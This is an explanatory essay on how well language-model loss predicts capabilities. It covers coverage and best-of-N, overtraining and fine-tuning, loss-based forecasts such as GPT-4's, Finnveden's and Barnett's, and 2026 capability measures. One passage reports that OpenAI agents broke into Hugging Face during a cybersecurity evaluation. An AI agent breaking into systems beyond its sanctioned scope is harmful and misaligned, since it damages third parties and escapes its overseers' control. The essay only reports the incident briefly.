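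### Coverage

In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. If a program can recognize correct responses, the system succeeds whenever at least one of the N is correct, and the chance of this is called pass@N. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@N depends on the base model's coverage, which is how much probability the model gives to good responses, and that the average loss can hide this property.

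To define it, draw a problem at random and then a response to it from the distribution that produced the training data. Let p be the probability of that response under the data distribution and q the probability that the model gives it. Then

Cov_N = the chance that p/q is at least N

Chen and colleagues call this the coverage profile. It is the share of the data's responses to which the model assigns at most 1/N of their probability under the data distribution, so a lower value means better coverage.

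In the simplest case, each problem has exactly one good response and the data always contain it, so p is 1. If the model gives that response probability q, N samples will include it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is about 95% if q is 3/N, and about 1% if q is 1/(100N). N samples will therefore find most of the responses whose probability the model underestimates by a factor much smaller than N, and hardly any of those it underestimates by a much larger factor.

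Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this by comparing best-of-N with a source of good responses, such as an expert. When the number of samples is proportional to N, the gap between their success rates is of the same order as Cov_N measured against that source. Good coverage is therefore sufficient to keep the gap small. It is also necessary, because when coverage is poor, there are tasks on which N samples will miss the responses needed to succeed.

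A model may solve a problem in a way the expert would not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if only the final answer matters, it is enough for the model to cover the right answers, even if it rarely reproduces the reasoning in the data. Their measure can therefore make a model look worse than it is.

The result also requires the data to contain good responses. If only 10% of the responses in the data are correct, a model can cover the data well and still need about ten times as many samples as it would if all of them were correct.

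### Two models with the same loss

Suppose the data contain one good response to each problem, and two models each have a KL divergence of 2 nats from the data, summed over the whole response. A perfect predictor would have zero loss here, so each model's loss is also 2 nats per response.

The "even" model gives every good response 13.5% of its correct probability, which is too low by a factor of e². The "patchy" model is exact on 90% of problems, but on the other 10% it gives the good response a probability that is too low by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Its average divergence is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 nats, the same as the even model's. Both models assign the missing probability to wrong responses.

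| Samples per problem | Even model solves | Patchy model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 90% |
| 10 | 77% | 90% |
| 30 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 90% |

With a single sample, the patchy model is far better. With ten, the even model solves most of the problems, and from 16 samples on it solves more than the patchy model. Even a million samples barely improve the patchy model's score, because its chance of finding any given missing response is only 0.2%. The coverage profile at N = 10 is zero for the even model and 10% for the patchy one, so it distinguishes two models with equal loss.

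The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q), while the coverage profile gives the share of responses for which ln(p/q) is at least ln N. Many moderate errors and a few very large ones can therefore produce the same loss but different coverage profiles.

### Why the guarantee fails for long responses

A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. If the model underrates a response by a factor of N, this response contributes ln N to the average, so when the average is low there can't be many such responses. Chen and colleagues give the bound

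Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

where KL is the divergence over the whole response. For the patchy model at N = e²⁰, the bound is 2/19, or 10.5%, which is very close to the true value of 10%. For the even model at N = 10 it is 143%, which says nothing, although the true value is zero.

According to the bound, missing at most a share ε of the good responses takes about e^(KL/ε) samples. With a divergence of 2 nats and a target of 10%, that is e²⁰, or 485 million. The number rises steeply with the length of the response because the divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 2 nats for a response of 200 tokens and 20 nats for one of 2,000. The same target would then take e²⁰⁰ samples for the longer response, a number with 87 digits. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so for them a small loss per token guarantees almost nothing about what repeated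 sampling will find.

Coverage can still be good when the divergence is large. Suppose a certain response occurs once in 1,000 cases, and a model learns from 500 examples by copying the frequencies it observes. There is a 61% chance that the response never appears in the examples. If it doesn't, the model will give it a probability of zero, and the model's expected loss will be infinite even though it fails to cover only one response in 1,000.

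Chen and colleagues observed something similar in small transformers that they trained to find paths through networks of numbered points. The paths crossed 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. On 5% of the problems, half of these layers offered two possible points, and the rule for choosing between them was too hard for the models to learn. If a model guesses evenly, each of these choices adds 0.69 nats to its loss, so longer paths have a higher divergence, but the failures are confined to the same 5% of problems. The divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile settled at about the same value for all three lengths.

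Their main theorem gives a reason to expect this. If a model gives a response 1/N of the probability it should, its loss rises by ln N nats each time that response appears in the training text. A model that underrates many of the responses this way would therefore have a higher training loss than one that doesn't, so training to minimize the loss tends to rule it out. The resulting guarantee does not depend directly on response length, and it can improve as N grows.

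The theorem assumes *realizability*, which means that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. Practical networks are unlikely to do this for text from the web. Without the assumption, the guarantee can depend on how far the best available model is from the data, though Chen and colleagues prove better results for some special cases. The theorem also describes the model with the lowest possible training loss, which ordinary training may not find. Chen and colleagues show that, in a simplified language model, a basic training method can give worse coverage for longer responses, and that rescaling its updates removes the problem.

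### A lower loss with worse coverage

Another path-finding experiment shows what can happen when a model can't fit its data exactly. Each problem had four valid paths, and the data contained one of them. One rule determined that path in 90% of the problems, and the opposite rule did in the other 10%. The prompt determined which rule applied, but this relationship was too difficult for the transformers to learn.

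Chen and colleagues first trained a transformer on a mixture that contained both kinds of problem in equal amounts, plus a third kind. They then fine-tuned it on the 90–10 mixture. The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but the coverage profile improved only until the model had learned both kinds of problem about equally well. It then got worse as the model came to favour the common rule.

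Suppose the common rule is right for 90% of problems, and a model can generate both paths but has no way to distinguish the right one. It minimizes its loss by giving the common rule's path a probability of 0.9 and the other path 0.1, for an average loss of 0.33 nats. If it gives each path 0.5, its loss is 0.69 nats. With one sample per problem, the lower-loss model solves 82% of the problems and the higher-loss model solves 50%. With ten samples, they solve 96.5% and 99.9%, respectively.

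The measured results followed this pattern. Across the saved copies of the model, divergence and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. The team designed the task to bring out this conflict, so the results don't show how often it arises in ordinary pretraining. Chen and colleagues also cite Feng Chen and others (2025), who found that pass@N can fall as training lowers the loss.

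Coverage, like the KL divergence, usually can't be measured directly because it depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. Distillation is an exception because the model learns from a larger one whose probabilities are available.

For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between saved copies of a model. They compare each copy with every rival and count the validation responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the copy does. The winner is the copy whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the path-finding experiment, the copies chosen this way had higher pass@N than the copy with the lowest divergence.

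### What reinforcement learning can reach

Reinforcement learning also relies on sampling, because it can only reward responses that the model produces. Suppose training goes over a problem 100,000 times and samples 64 responses each time. The even model would get about nine of the first 64 right, and training could make right responses more common until the model usually solved the problem in one attempt. On one of its blind spots, the patchy model would have a 1.3% chance of producing even one right response in all 6.4 million attempts. The even model could therefore overtake the patchy one after reinforcement learning, although they had the same pretraining loss and the patchy model began with a far better score.

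Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. Chen and colleagues report that Yue and others (2025) and Wu and others (2025) found a model's best-of-N performance to be a strong indicator of how well it will do after reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to know what post-training might achieve can therefore learn more from pass@N on the relevant problems than from a single answer to each.

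However, coverage doesn't set a firm limit. The calculation treats each problem separately, but a model may learn a method on easier problems and then apply it to one it could never have solved by chance. Chen and colleagues say the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear, and their proofs that coverage is necessary concern best-of-N.

### When longer pretraining hurts

In fine-tuning, developers supply examples of good responses, so the model doesn't have to find them itself. But fine-tuning can damage what the model learned earlier, and Springer and colleagues found that this damage increases with the length of pretraining. They call the result *catastrophic overtraining*.

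"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" describes experiments on copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model's scores kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on standard tests such as ARC. Its results were about as good as those of a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

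On its own this would be modest evidence. Nishida and colleagues found that scores can change by two or three points from one saved copy to the next. All the copies also came from one training run with a gradually falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

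Adding random noise of a fixed size to a model's parameters raised its perplexity on C4, and the increase was larger the longer the model had trained. With more training, the perplexity after adding noise first fell, because the model's improvement outweighed this growing increase, and later rose as the increase outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and larger changes to the parameters made the rise begin earlier in training.

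Springer and colleagues explain this with a simple linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Each pattern it learns lowers the loss but also adds something that later noise can distort. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by about s², and the noise then raises it by about c × s, where c depends on the size of the noise and of the network. Learning patterns weaker than c therefore does more harm than good if noise follows. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a model can become more accurate and more fragile at the same time.

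Developers can limit the damage with a lower learning rate, though the model may then learn less of the new task. Even with the learning rate that worked best for each task, very long pretraining eventually raised perplexity on C4 for four of the six tasks, and on the task itself for two. If the best learning rate falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer, perplexity on both C4 and the task can keep improving, and the model with the lower pretraining loss remains the better choice.

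OLMo-1B began to get worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 or so that make the best use of computing power. Springer and colleagues saw no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. It isn't known whether training that model on more text would produce the effect. Springer and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that longer training improves transfer, because Liu's models trained until their loss levelled off, which models trained on web text rarely do.

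### Choosing a model to fine-tune

Developers often have to choose between base models of the same size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity helps with this choice. They pretrained 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, varying factors such as the training objective and the data, and then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. They compared the versions in pairs to see whether perplexity predicted which would do better after fine-tuning.

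They concluded that perplexity was a misleading guide. Other measures they derived from pretraining reduced the error rate by more than half. If perplexity picked the wrong model in 40% of pairs, for example, the new measures would do so in fewer than 20%. Because the models were all the same size, the test excluded the large differences in loss that come with scale. Some were also trained on different data, so there is little reason to expect loss to rank their abilities correctly even before fine-tuning.

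Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that choosing a model by its loss can pick the wrong one, even among models with the same size and training data. They varied only the weight decay, which sets how much each training step shrinks every parameter towards zero. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. The table shows three versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after training on 210 billion tokens. The accuracy is an average over five tests, including HellaSwag and ARC. The last column ranks the versions by their average result after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems.

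| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 13.6 | 61% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 13.7 | 60% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 15.0 | 56% | 2 |

Base models with lower loss had higher accuracy, but the one with the lowest loss benefited least from fine-tuning. The first two losses differ very little, so the version with a weight decay of 1.0 is a more striking example. Its perplexity was 10% higher than the standard version's and its accuracy was five points lower, but it did better after fine-tuning.

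Han and colleagues suggest several reasons. With stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the model's internal representations, and the model overfitted its training text less. Both could make the model easier to adapt, but the team presents them as correlations. The effect of weight decay is better established, because the experiments varied only weight decay.

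Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning. In models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, raising the weight decay above 0.1 improved both loss and fine-tuned results, up to a point. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the same setting gave the lowest loss and the best fine-tuned results, though the team tried only three settings at that size. They did not test reinforcement learning. They caution that a markedly lower loss may matter more than easier adaptation for very large models or models trained for much longer.

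### How the loss was lowered

The fine-tuning studies by Springer, Zeng, Han and their colleagues mostly compared models of the same size, and the results may be different when a lower loss comes from a larger model. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, varied model size, amount of data and length of training separately. They trained models to fill in missing symbols in molecules written as strings, then fine-tuned them to predict chemical properties in 36 tasks.

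Pretraining loss fell with larger models, more data or longer training. Larger models, with up to 204 million parameters, also tended to do better on the tasks after fine-tuning. More data helped at first, but performance slipped when the data grew from 2.7 to 5.3 billion tokens. With longer training, fine-tuned performance levelled off during the first pass through the data, although loss kept falling through four passes. When fine-tuning was replaced by a simple classifier or regression trained on the model's fixed internal representations, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks.

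Sagawa and Kojima also tested the flatness measure that Liu and colleagues had proposed to distinguish models with the same loss, and found that it didn't reliably predict performance either. Molecules are very different from ordinary language, and these models were small, so the exact turning points won't carry over to larger models of ordinary language. But the experiment separates the effects of different ways of lowering the loss. A developer who lowers the loss by training a larger model has better reason to expect an improvement after fine-tuning than one who lowers it by the same amount with more passes over the same data.

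## What forecasters have predicted from loss

A developer planning a large training run would like to know the result before paying for it. OpenAI attempted such a forecast for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers trained a series of much smaller models with the same methods and fitted the curve

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the floor. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The researchers made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its results, and the final loss came out very close to it. They measured loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which was not in the training data.

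Branwen always accepted that loss was predictable, so forecasts of what a model can do are a harder test of his argument than forecasts of its loss. OpenAI made both kinds.

### GPT-4's coding scores

HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems, it roughly followed

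−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The left side resembles a loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes any working program, whereas the ordinary loss concerns one particular text. Suppose it is 3 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. The typical pass rate then rises from 5% to 22%, 47% and 69% over three such increases, and a forecaster who has seen only the first few small models can extend the curve.

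OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its forecasts before training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI judged its own forecasts and published a chart for only one of the six groups.

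The method works only for problems that small models can occasionally solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The researchers therefore used problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would score zero on an ordinary test but would still provide a usable point on this curve.

OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, that it could not have forecast this way. A model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision given the odds, even if the outcome was unlucky. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

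### From loss to accuracy in two steps

For multiple-choice tests, developers often forecast the loss on the right answers first and then convert it to accuracy. Meta used this method to forecast how its Llama 3 model would score on ARC-Challenge, and reported that the forecast was only slightly too low. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues applied it to eight tests in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024).

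In the first step, they fitted a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's to the loss on the right answers, in bits per byte. In the second, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss L to accuracy:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the room for improvement above it, L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is. On a test with four options, b is 0.25 and a is 0.75. If k is 8 and L₀ is 0.6, accuracy is 28% at a loss of 1.0, 38% at 0.8 and 63% at 0.6. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by 3 points at a loss of 0.6, but by less than half a point at a loss of 1.0.

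The team fitted both curves to a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. They then forecast the scores of two larger OLMo 2 models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens respectively. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the computing power used for the two large models.

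On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa (a test of reasoning about social situations), the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy for both models. Over all eight tests, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. When the team tried to predict accuracy from model size and data without first predicting loss, the average error exceeded 30 points.

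They also tried replacing the loss on the right answers with the loss on ordinary web text from C4. The table shows prediction errors for the 13-billion-parameter model as a percentage of its actual score.

| Test | Forecast through loss on right answers | Forecast through loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| HellaSwag | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| PIQA | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Social IQa | 2.7% | 7.6% |
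| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 11.4% | 1.9% |

General loss gave better forecasts on ARC-Easy, and on ARC-Challenge it reduced the forecast error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4%. General loss can therefore support good forecasts of particular test scores, once someone has measured them on a series of related models. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that the web text may happen to cover subjects similar to those in these tests.

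*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out that multiple-choice scores also depend on the wrong options, so a loss that includes them should in principle improve forecasts. When Bhagia and colleagues used such a loss, the forecasts for a few tests improved, but the error on MMLU rose to about 20%. It is evidently hard to predict how the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options will change with scale.

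The team made the task easier by leaving out BoolQ and WinoGrande, whose results were too noisy, and by scoring each option by its loss without showing the model the full list of options. The usual format, in which the model sees all the options and picks a letter, produces scores at chance until models have several billion parameters, so a ladder of small models would have produced no trend to extrapolate. The forecasts are accurate for abilities that improve gradually, but they don't predict when models will be able to answer in the usual format.

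A forecaster can tell in advance which forecasts to distrust, because forecasting errors tended to be largest on the tests where a small model's loss fluctuated most between its last ten saved copies (a correlation of 0.82 across the tests).

### Foreseeing a jump by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast an ability while all existing models still scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning models on examples of a task made the jump in scores appear in weaker models, and that using more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

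Suppose that models with a loss of 2.5 begin to succeed at a task after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, models at 2.4 after 1,000, and models at 2.3 after 100. Each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the required loss by 0.1. If the pattern holds, models will need a loss of 2.2 to succeed with ten examples, which is few enough to fit in a prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.25 could make this forecast even though prompting alone would show no sign of the ability. The developer could then use a scaling law to estimate how much computing power is needed to reach 2.2.

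This is the closest anyone has come to the warning that Branwen thought loss could not give, but it has a short range. In some cases, Snell and colleagues could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a fourfold increase would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.035 nats per token. The forecaster also needs to know the task in advance and have examples of it.

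### Errors that grow with distance

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends these methods to tests in which a model writes its own answer, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) takes into account the context that a model receives. Only 39% of tasks in one large dataset followed a simple curve, so it is risky to rely on any such formula without checking it for the task in question.

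Forecasts of the loss itself also become unreliable when they extrapolate far from very small models. Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted the same scaling law to several different samples of 128 training runs, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because the predictions there depended more on the estimated floor of the loss, which varied widely between samples. Better experiments reduced the error at moderate distances. For example, gradually lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error of the prediction for a 268-million-parameter model by 98%.

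Not every forecaster can expect to repeat OpenAI's success in predicting loss across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power. OpenAI designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales, and it was forecasting a single loss curve for a model it was already training. Forecasts of overall AI progress use models that different people trained in different ways, and they extend the curves much further.

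### Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3's scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden asked how much larger models would have to be to score nearly perfectly on the tests in the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had reported scores for eight models of different sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result. He then plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss.

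He used loss instead of size because the small models had trained on far more text than was efficient, which made them unusually good for their size. His approach assumes that models with equal loss have equal ability, and later experiments have largely confirmed this for models trained on the same data.

Performance in most categories improved at similar rates, in nearly straight lines, and GPT-3 fitted the trend from the smaller models. Arithmetic and unscrambling letters were exceptions, where performance stayed flat at first and then rose quickly. Finnveden thought this was because they were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick. Another exception was a test made up of questions chosen to fool language models.

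Finnveden used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the cost of reaching a given loss. Two of their formulas conflict for models beyond about a trillion parameters, where one predicts that a given loss takes less computing power than the other does. Finnveden used the more pessimistic one. He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's computing power, and that 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough. At 2020 prices, the latter range would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better methods and cheaper hardware might reduce that to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

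*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) updated the chart with Google's 540-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 is a stronger test of the forecast, because in March 2023 it scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 96.3% on ARC, both about 95% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On WinoGrande it scored 87.5%, or 75% of the way. OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, but the largest known training runs at the time used about 30 times as much as GPT-3. If GPT-4 used anywhere near that amount, it scored almost perfectly on some of the tests much sooner than Finnveden expected.

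The comparison isn't entirely fair, because he was forecasting an average over many tests and assumed that training methods stayed the same. He had also said that his S-shaped curves were more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it. He correctly predicted steady improvement across many kinds of test, but overestimated the computing power needed.

Finnveden expected a model with near-perfect test scores to be easy to adapt to customer service, assistant work and routine programming, but probably not to most other work. None of the tests measured long-term planning or new scientific ideas, so extrapolating the scores could not show when models would gain those abilities.

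### Barnett's distance from the floor

In 2021 Barnett extrapolated the trend in language models' perplexity to predict when it would reach estimates of human perplexity. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), he explains that this approach was mistaken. He had used the entropy of text as the human level, but according to the Chinchilla formula, a model would need unlimited computing power to reach it. A usable forecast needs a target slightly above the entropy and a reason for choosing that target.

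In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu based the target on how long a model can write before a judge can tell its text from a person's. They call the average length over many attempts the model's *k-performance*. They argue that if a model can write whole research papers that experts can't distinguish from those of good scientists, it must be about as competent as those scientists at whatever writing such papers requires.

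The derivation uses the ideal judge described earlier, who knows both the true probabilities and the model's. The judge starts with even odds that a human, rather than the model, wrote the text. If a human did write it, each token raises the logarithm of those odds, on average, by the KL divergence, which is how far the model's loss is above the floor.

Suppose the judge stops at 90% confidence in either direction. The odds are then 9 to 1, and their logarithm is 2.20. The judge is right nine times out of ten, so the average change in the logarithm is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. By a theorem known as Wald's identity, this equals the average number of tokens multiplied by the divergence per token. The length is therefore

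k = 1.76 × s / KL

The factor s is 1 for an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu call it the *slowdown* and use larger values for people, who notice only some of the evidence in a text. At 0.157 nats above the floor, Chinchilla would be detectable after about 11 tokens by an ideal judge and after 560 by a person with a slowdown of 50. (The figure of 15 tokens given earlier was for a judge who waits for odds of ten to one in favour of human authorship.)

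A scaling law then gives the computing power needed for any length. The table shows the result for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper. Researchers measure the computing power used for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as a multiplication. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Slowdown | Length at which a person detects Chinchilla | FLOP for 10,000 tokens, refitted formula | FLOP for 10,000 tokens, original formula |
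|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 tokens | 5 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁷ |
| 50 | 560 tokens | 6 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10³² |
| 250 | 2,800 tokens | 7 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

The forecast depends heavily on the slowdown, which nobody had measured. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged the guesses of Epoch AI's staff and got a range of about 10 to 290. To narrow it, they proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. OpenAI's earlier test with news articles suggests that the slowdown is well above 20, because people could barely identify GPT-3 articles a few hundred tokens long, while an ideal judge would have needed about nine tokens.

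The required length is also a guess, with a range of about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens. Barnett's central estimate was that *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, would take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP to train with 2022 methods. A reader who ran the accompanying program got a median date of about 2041. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* lets users change the assumptions about investment and other factors, but Epoch AI warns that the results aren't the authors' overall view of when such AI will arrive.

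### Objections to Barnett's method

Barnett presented the method as an upper bound, because a model that people can't tell from a skilled human must be competent, but a competent model may still be easy to recognize, as a superhuman Go program is. If developers find a more efficient way to build capable systems than making them imitate human text almost perfectly, the bound could be far too high. Barnett also expected that the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He acknowledged that people may not be able to infer much about a model's abilities from its loss alone. Branwen had told him something similar in 2021.

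*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists among the method's assumptions that performance will keep improving as current scaling laws predict. The table shows how much the estimated computing power depends on this assumption. The original and refitted formulas describe the same training runs, but their estimates of the computing power needed for a slowdown of 50 differ by a factor of more than 100.

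Readers of Barnett's post raised several other objections:

- The fitted floor might reflect the limits of one type of model and one collection of text instead of the entropy of language. Barnett replied that the two should coincide for a sufficiently flexible model, though he accepted that a limited context could keep them apart.
- The loss on web pages may fall without any improvement on scientific papers, for example if developers add text that has nothing to do with science. Barnett agreed and said he had no scaling law for scientific text.
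- A short text can take a great deal of thought. An equation that describes a law of nature may be ten tokens long, but finding it takes much more than writing ten plausible tokens.
- Scientists have to observe the world as well as write about it. Barnett said the method was meant to predict reliable reasoning over long texts, which might not transform the economy immediately.

The objection about short texts seems the most damaging, because if it is right, text length may not measure the difficulty of a task at all. A model could write a 10,000-token paper in a convincing style but get the central result wrong. An ideal judge would detect this, but the method relies on human judges, and using a constant slowdown means assuming that they miss deep errors no more often than superficial ones.

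Another reader predicted that progress would be faster in fields where a model can easily act and see the result, such as programming and mathematics. This has held up well, because developers of reasoning models can use reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answers. No known training run has come near 10³⁰ FLOP, so Barnett's central estimate hasn't been tested. The estimate may still be right as an upper bound, but it gave no indication of the abilities that post-training has added since 2023.

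### Branwen's questions about particular abilities

Branwen's imaginary forecaster could not say when models would solve Winograd schemas, learn from examples in a prompt, support a large business or break into computers. Enough has happened since 2021 to check whether a forecaster could have used loss trends to predict when each of these would happen.

Winograd schemas, which test whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to, are the most favourable case. Scores rose steadily as loss fell in both Finnveden's charts and later experiments by Du and colleagues. On WinoGrande, a larger set of such problems, GPT-3.5 scored 81.6%, PaLM 85.1% and GPT-4 87.5%. A forecaster in 2021 could have combined the loss trend with existing scores to predict when models would reach 85%, though only roughly, because WinoGrande scores are noisy. Bhagia and colleagues' forecast for WinoGrande was off by 9%,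 and would have been worse if errors in its two steps hadn't partly cancelled out.

Before GPT-3, nobody had been measuring how well models learned from examples in the prompt. Once OpenAI had tested eight models, the improvement looked fairly smooth in most categories, and someone with the same tests and a few small models could probably have extrapolated it. But the loss chart available in 2018 gave forecasters no reason to look for the ability and no way to predict when it would appear.

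OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Loss trends could not have predicted this growth, because revenue depends on what customers will pay and what competitors offer. ChatGPT, OpenAI's best-known product, also relied on post-training to make a text predictor useful to ordinary people.

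The question about hacking had the highest stakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an August 2026 report by the research organization METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its success depends on its training for such work, its tools and how reliably it completes long sequences of steps. A forecaster can't infer any of these from pretraining loss. Tests of hacking skills could have shown a trend, but a forecaster could have extended it without using the loss.

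Branwen was therefore right about three of the four, given what people could have known in 2021. Loss helped with Winograd schemas only because researchers already had scores to pair with it.

### What forecasters use in 2026

Most forecasters now extrapolate measures of what finished systems can do, much as Christiano recommended in 2021. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each benchmark, assuming that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues similarly inferred hidden variables from benchmark scores and used these in place of scale to predict other scores, as Lourie and colleagues recount. Neither method needs a model's loss, so both work for systems whose developers publish nothing about training.

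METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures *time horizons*. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Barnett also wanted to express ability as a length, but he used length of text, while METR uses working time. A short answer that takes hours to find therefore counts as a long task for METR.

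| System | Date | Capabilities Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The index values come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and those for the two Claude models come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). According to Epoch AI, the best index score has recently risen by about 14 points a year.

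Both measures have limits that Branwen would recognize. An index value of 167 means no more by itself than a perplexity of 7. The benchmarks behind it make it informative, but it can't cover an ability that none of them tests. Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing systems as scores approach perfect. METR has the same problem, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

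Even a smooth trend in time horizons can produce very different forecasts. METR's January figures implied that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. Over a year, a 16-hour horizon would grow about 17-fold at the first rate, to roughly seven working weeks, and 8-fold at the second, to roughly three. METR also reduced recent values by up to 20% in March 2026 after correcting its method. A system that succeeds half the time on such tasks may still be too unreliable for many jobs.

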